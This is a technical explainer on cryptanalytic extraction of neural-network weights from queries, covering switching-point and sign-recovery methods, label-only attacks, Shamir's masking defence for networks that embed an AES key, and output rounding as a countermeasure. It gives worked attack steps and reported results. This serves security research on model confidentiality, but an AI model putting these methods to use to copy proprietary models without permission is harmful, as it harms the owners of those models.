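The main difficulty is that the transformation accepts any inner network that is correct on bits. Such a network might return 3,000,000 for a fractional input whenever a certain key bit is 1. In float32, the output STEP would turn this into 1.5, and subtracting a mask of 1 would leave 0.5, which the attacker can see. A second clamp before the output STEP would prevent this. But if the inner network overflows and produces NaN, the mask cannot hide it, because NaN minus any number is still NaN.

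## Extracting weights with real-valued queries

The natural implementation of AES stores its key in the network's weights, so recovering the key is a special case of recovering weights. Other attacks recover all the weights of an ordinary trained ReLU network from its outputs, usually to copy a model that was expensive to train. According to Shamir, the defence that protects the key also stops these attacks and "automatically" protects every other weight.

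### Reading weights from a change of slope

A switching point of a neuron is an input where the number inside its ReLU equals 0, so the neuron turns on or off there. The network's slope changes at this point by an amount that depends on the neuron's weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses these changes to recover a network layer by layer.

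Suppose a network computes 3ReLU(2x1 - 4x2 - 1), and the attacker knows only that it has two inputs and one hidden neuron. The attacker keeps x2 at 0 and varies x1.

| x1 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The first two outputs lie on a line of slope 0 and the last two on a line of slope 6. These lines meet at x1 = 0.5, so (0.5, 0) is a switching point. The attacker can check this by querying that point. If more than one neuron had switched between the two pairs of queries, the output would normally differ from the predicted 0.

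Next, the attacker measures the slope on both sides of this point in each input direction. The slope changes by 6 for x1 and by -12 for x2. Each change is the weight of that input times the neuron's outgoing weight, so the ratio of the two input weights is 1 to -2. Using 1 and -2 as the weights, the attacker solves 0.5 - 2(0) + b = 0 at the switching point and gets b = -0.5. The attacker's copy is 6ReLU(x1 - 2x2 - 0.5), which computes the same function as the original even though its weights differ.

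In this example, the output is flat on the side where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides, so the attacker can't see on which side the neuron is off. The reversed neuron ReLU(-x1 + 2x2 + 0.5) has the same switching points and the same change of slope, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(-z) differ only by the linear function z. The attacker therefore has to find one more sign for each neuron, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations of these signs.

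Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and repeat the attack on the second. This is harder because they can't set the second layer's inputs freely. For a given input, about half of the first layer's neurons output 0, which hides the second-layer weights that multiply those outputs. The attacker has to combine several switching points of the same second-layer neuron to recover all of its weights.

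The attack on an AES key needs far less, because the design is public and the neuron ReLU(x - k) can switch only at 0 or 1.

### From exact outputs to labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a classifier for handwritten digits with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^-25, or about 0.00000003. The deeper networks they extracted were tiny, because the attack generally had to try all combinations of signs.

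Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this obstacle. They move the input slightly in a direction that strongly affects one neuron and has little effect on the others. The output changes more if the neuron is on, because a ReLU that is off blocks the change. Repeating this at 200 points usually settled the sign. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers of 256 neurons, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out that this experiment tested only the sign-finding step of the extraction.

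These attacks use exact numerical outputs, but many classifiers return only a label such as "dog" or "car". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that labels can be enough to extract the weights. The attacker finds a point where the label changes and follows the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, so a bend marks a point where one does. The attacker can use several bends caused by the same neuron to recover its weights up to a common factor.

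They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that, for trained networks, the part of the program that finds the signs read the network's internal values, which a real attacker can't see.

### Neurons that never switch

Label-only extraction also assumes that the attacker can make every neuron switch on and off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (CRYPTO 2026), Ito et al. found that this assumption becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. In the 20-layer networks they trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, some neurons were almost always on or almost always off, and the chance of seeing the most extreme ones switch fell exponentially with depth.

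An attacker can ignore neurons that are always off because they contribute nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on affects every later layer, and the same paper shows that omitting even one causes errors that can stop the attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had considered this case but found no always-on neurons in their trained networks, which had at most eight hidden layers.

Cross-layer extraction handles neurons that are on for almost every input. While such a neuron is on, it outputs a plain weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. The neurons in that layer do switch on and off, which lets the attacker recover the combined weights. The copy can differ from the original only on the extremely rare inputs that turn the neuron off.

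In September 2026, Ito and colleagues combined this method with a new way of finding signs, which needs no extra queries because it reuses the bends already collected. With 50 bends per neuron, the sign-finding step found 506 of 510 signs in a trained network with layers of 128 neurons. They then extracted complete trained networks from labels alone. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons (at most 96 hidden neurons), and the copies gave the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

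Other work from 2026 makes individual steps faster or extends them to new kinds of network:

- **Signs and grouping:** *Normal Alignment* (2026) finds signs from labels without trying all combinations, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by neuron.
- **Convolutional networks:** Attacks now cover this common type of image network, but the algebraic paper notes that they still need exact outputs if the network uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.
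- **Recurrent networks:** Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extend extraction to networks that process sequences.

These attacks are still far from working on large commercial models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and simple, fairly small networks, and considers them inapplicable to its own larger convolutional models in 16-bit arithmetic. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on precision somewhat by measuring the change of slope in all of a network's outputs at once, which gives several estimates of the same weights without extra queries. The gain was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic.

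### Does the defence for keys protect every weight?

Shamir argues that extraction attacks can't distinguish key bits from other weights, so a defence that hides the key must also hide the other weights. This argument is not a proof, but for networks whose legitimate inputs are bits, the conclusion follows from the defence's security proof. A protected network's output on any query depends only on the query and on the inner network's output at a single bit string. Therefore, if two inner networks agree on all bit strings, their protected versions compute the same function.

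For example, a single query at (0.2, 1) distinguishes the two versions of XOR, because the back-to-back version returns 0.8 and the version with corner width 1/2 returns 0.6. With the wrapper, both return 0.4, and they also agree at every other input. The inner network's switching points can matter only in the danger zone, where the output is always 0. In exact arithmetic, an extraction attack would therefore find only the wrapper's kinks, which are public.

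The wrapper protects only what is inside it. If a builder places protected AES in front of a language model, the language model's weights are as exposed as before. The output rounding also has to change if the inner network returns scores instead of bits. For scores between 0 and 1, clipping can replace the output STEP, and the proof still holds because anyone who knows the score for the rounded input can subtract the mask.

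An attacker who can query the function only on bits may still be able to copy it. Suppose a lender's network takes 20 yes-or-no answers and adds a fixed number of points for each yes. An attacker who sends 20 noes, and then a single yes in each position in turn, learns the whole formula from 21 queries. An attacker can copy any function of 20 bits by querying all of its inputs. There are about a million, which is fewer than the queries that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used for their digit classifier. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, Eric Baum had an algorithm in 1991 that provably learns networks of up to four neurons from the labels of chosen inputs.

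Hiding the weights does little to protect the lender in this case, because extraction attackers want a working copy of the model. AES, by contrast, was designed so that nobody can feasibly predict new ciphertexts from the answers to bit-valued queries.

### Why it fails for image classifiers

A greyscale pixel usually has a brightness level from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the network receives this level divided by 255. A single pixel with a level from 85 to 170 puts the whole image in the danger zone, and a protected classifier would return 0 for every class. Darker and brighter greys cause the same problem when enough pixels have them. In an otherwise black image, 85 pixels at level 1 are enough to raise the mask to 1, and a standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels.

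Removing the mask would make the classifier usable again but would expose its slopes. Rounding every pixel to black or white would keep the protection, but the classifier would receive no grey values.

The builder could instead send each pixel as eight bits, which turns a digit image into 6,272 bits. The wrapper works as proved, but it no longer hides much, because the permitted bit strings include every greyscale image. The earlier one-neuron network, with its output divided by 3 to keep it between 0 and 1, is an example. When x2 is 0, levels 0 and 100 for x1 give the output 0, while levels 200 and 255 give 0.569 and 1. The line through the last two points reaches 0 at level 127.5, the switching point, even though no permitted input has that level.

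This calculation follows from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tried such an attack on a full network. The published attacks assume any real number is allowed. In a deep network, many linear regions may be too small to contain enough permitted images, so restricting the inputs could still make extraction harder. But the security proof doesn't guarantee this, because it treats everything an attacker can learn from permitted inputs as public.

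### Rounding the outputs

Another defence, which takes less work and also suits image classifiers, is to round the network's answers in ordinary code. Suppose the one-neuron network with outputs 3 and 9 has its answers rounded to one decimal place. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.001 changes the exact output from 3 to 3.006, but the attacker sees 3.0 both times and measures a slope of 0.

The attacker can respond to rounding by taking larger steps. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 still gives a slope of 6. Rounding can change a measured slope by at most the rounding step divided by the distance between the two inputs, so the attacker places the inputs as far apart as possible without making another neuron switch.

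In their 2026 report *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding outputs to 32 bits stopped the original 2020 attack in all nine trials and changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. Their own attack, which uses larger steps, did much better against six small networks with one hidden layer.

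| Output precision | Rounding step | Networks extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.0000000005 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 bits | 0.000002 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 bits | 0.000008 | 5 of 6 |
| 16 bits | 0.00003 | 1 of 6 |
| 14 bits or fewer | 0.0001 or more | 0 of 6 |

The report counts an extraction as successful if the copy's average error is below half the average size of the output, which is a generous standard. Rounding changes the outputs by about five parts in a million at 16 bits and about one in a thousand at 8 bits. Noman and colleagues conclude that 8 bits are safe, but in one of their own experiments, on a network with two hidden layers, the attack reached an error of 11 to 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits and failed only at 4. This result makes the 8-bit threshold doubtful, though a single network isn't enough to establish a new one.

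Larger steps also help against networks without ReLUs. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) attacks a smooth component of language models, assuming direct access to it. When the component's outputs were rounded to four decimals, using steps 30 times as large raised the score for recovered weight directions from 0.33 to 0.92.

Returning only a label is the most drastic form of rounding. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov expected this to defeat their attack easily, and it did, but later attacks work with labels alone. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that limiting output precision does not generally prevent extraction.

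Wu and colleagues also broke TraintoDefend, a 2025 defence that leaves the outputs alone and trains neurons to have similar weights. Its designers hoped that similar neurons would switch together and blur the measurements. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons could still switch separately, and that the older attack failed because it mixed up their measurements when sorting them. With a stricter comparison, the attack went from recovering no first-layer neuron's weights to recovering them all, up to a common factor, in all six networks tested.

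Rounding the outputs would not secure an unprotected AES network either, because the attack that sets two entries of a plaintext byte to 1/2 needs only ciphertexts whose bits are all exactly 0 or 1.
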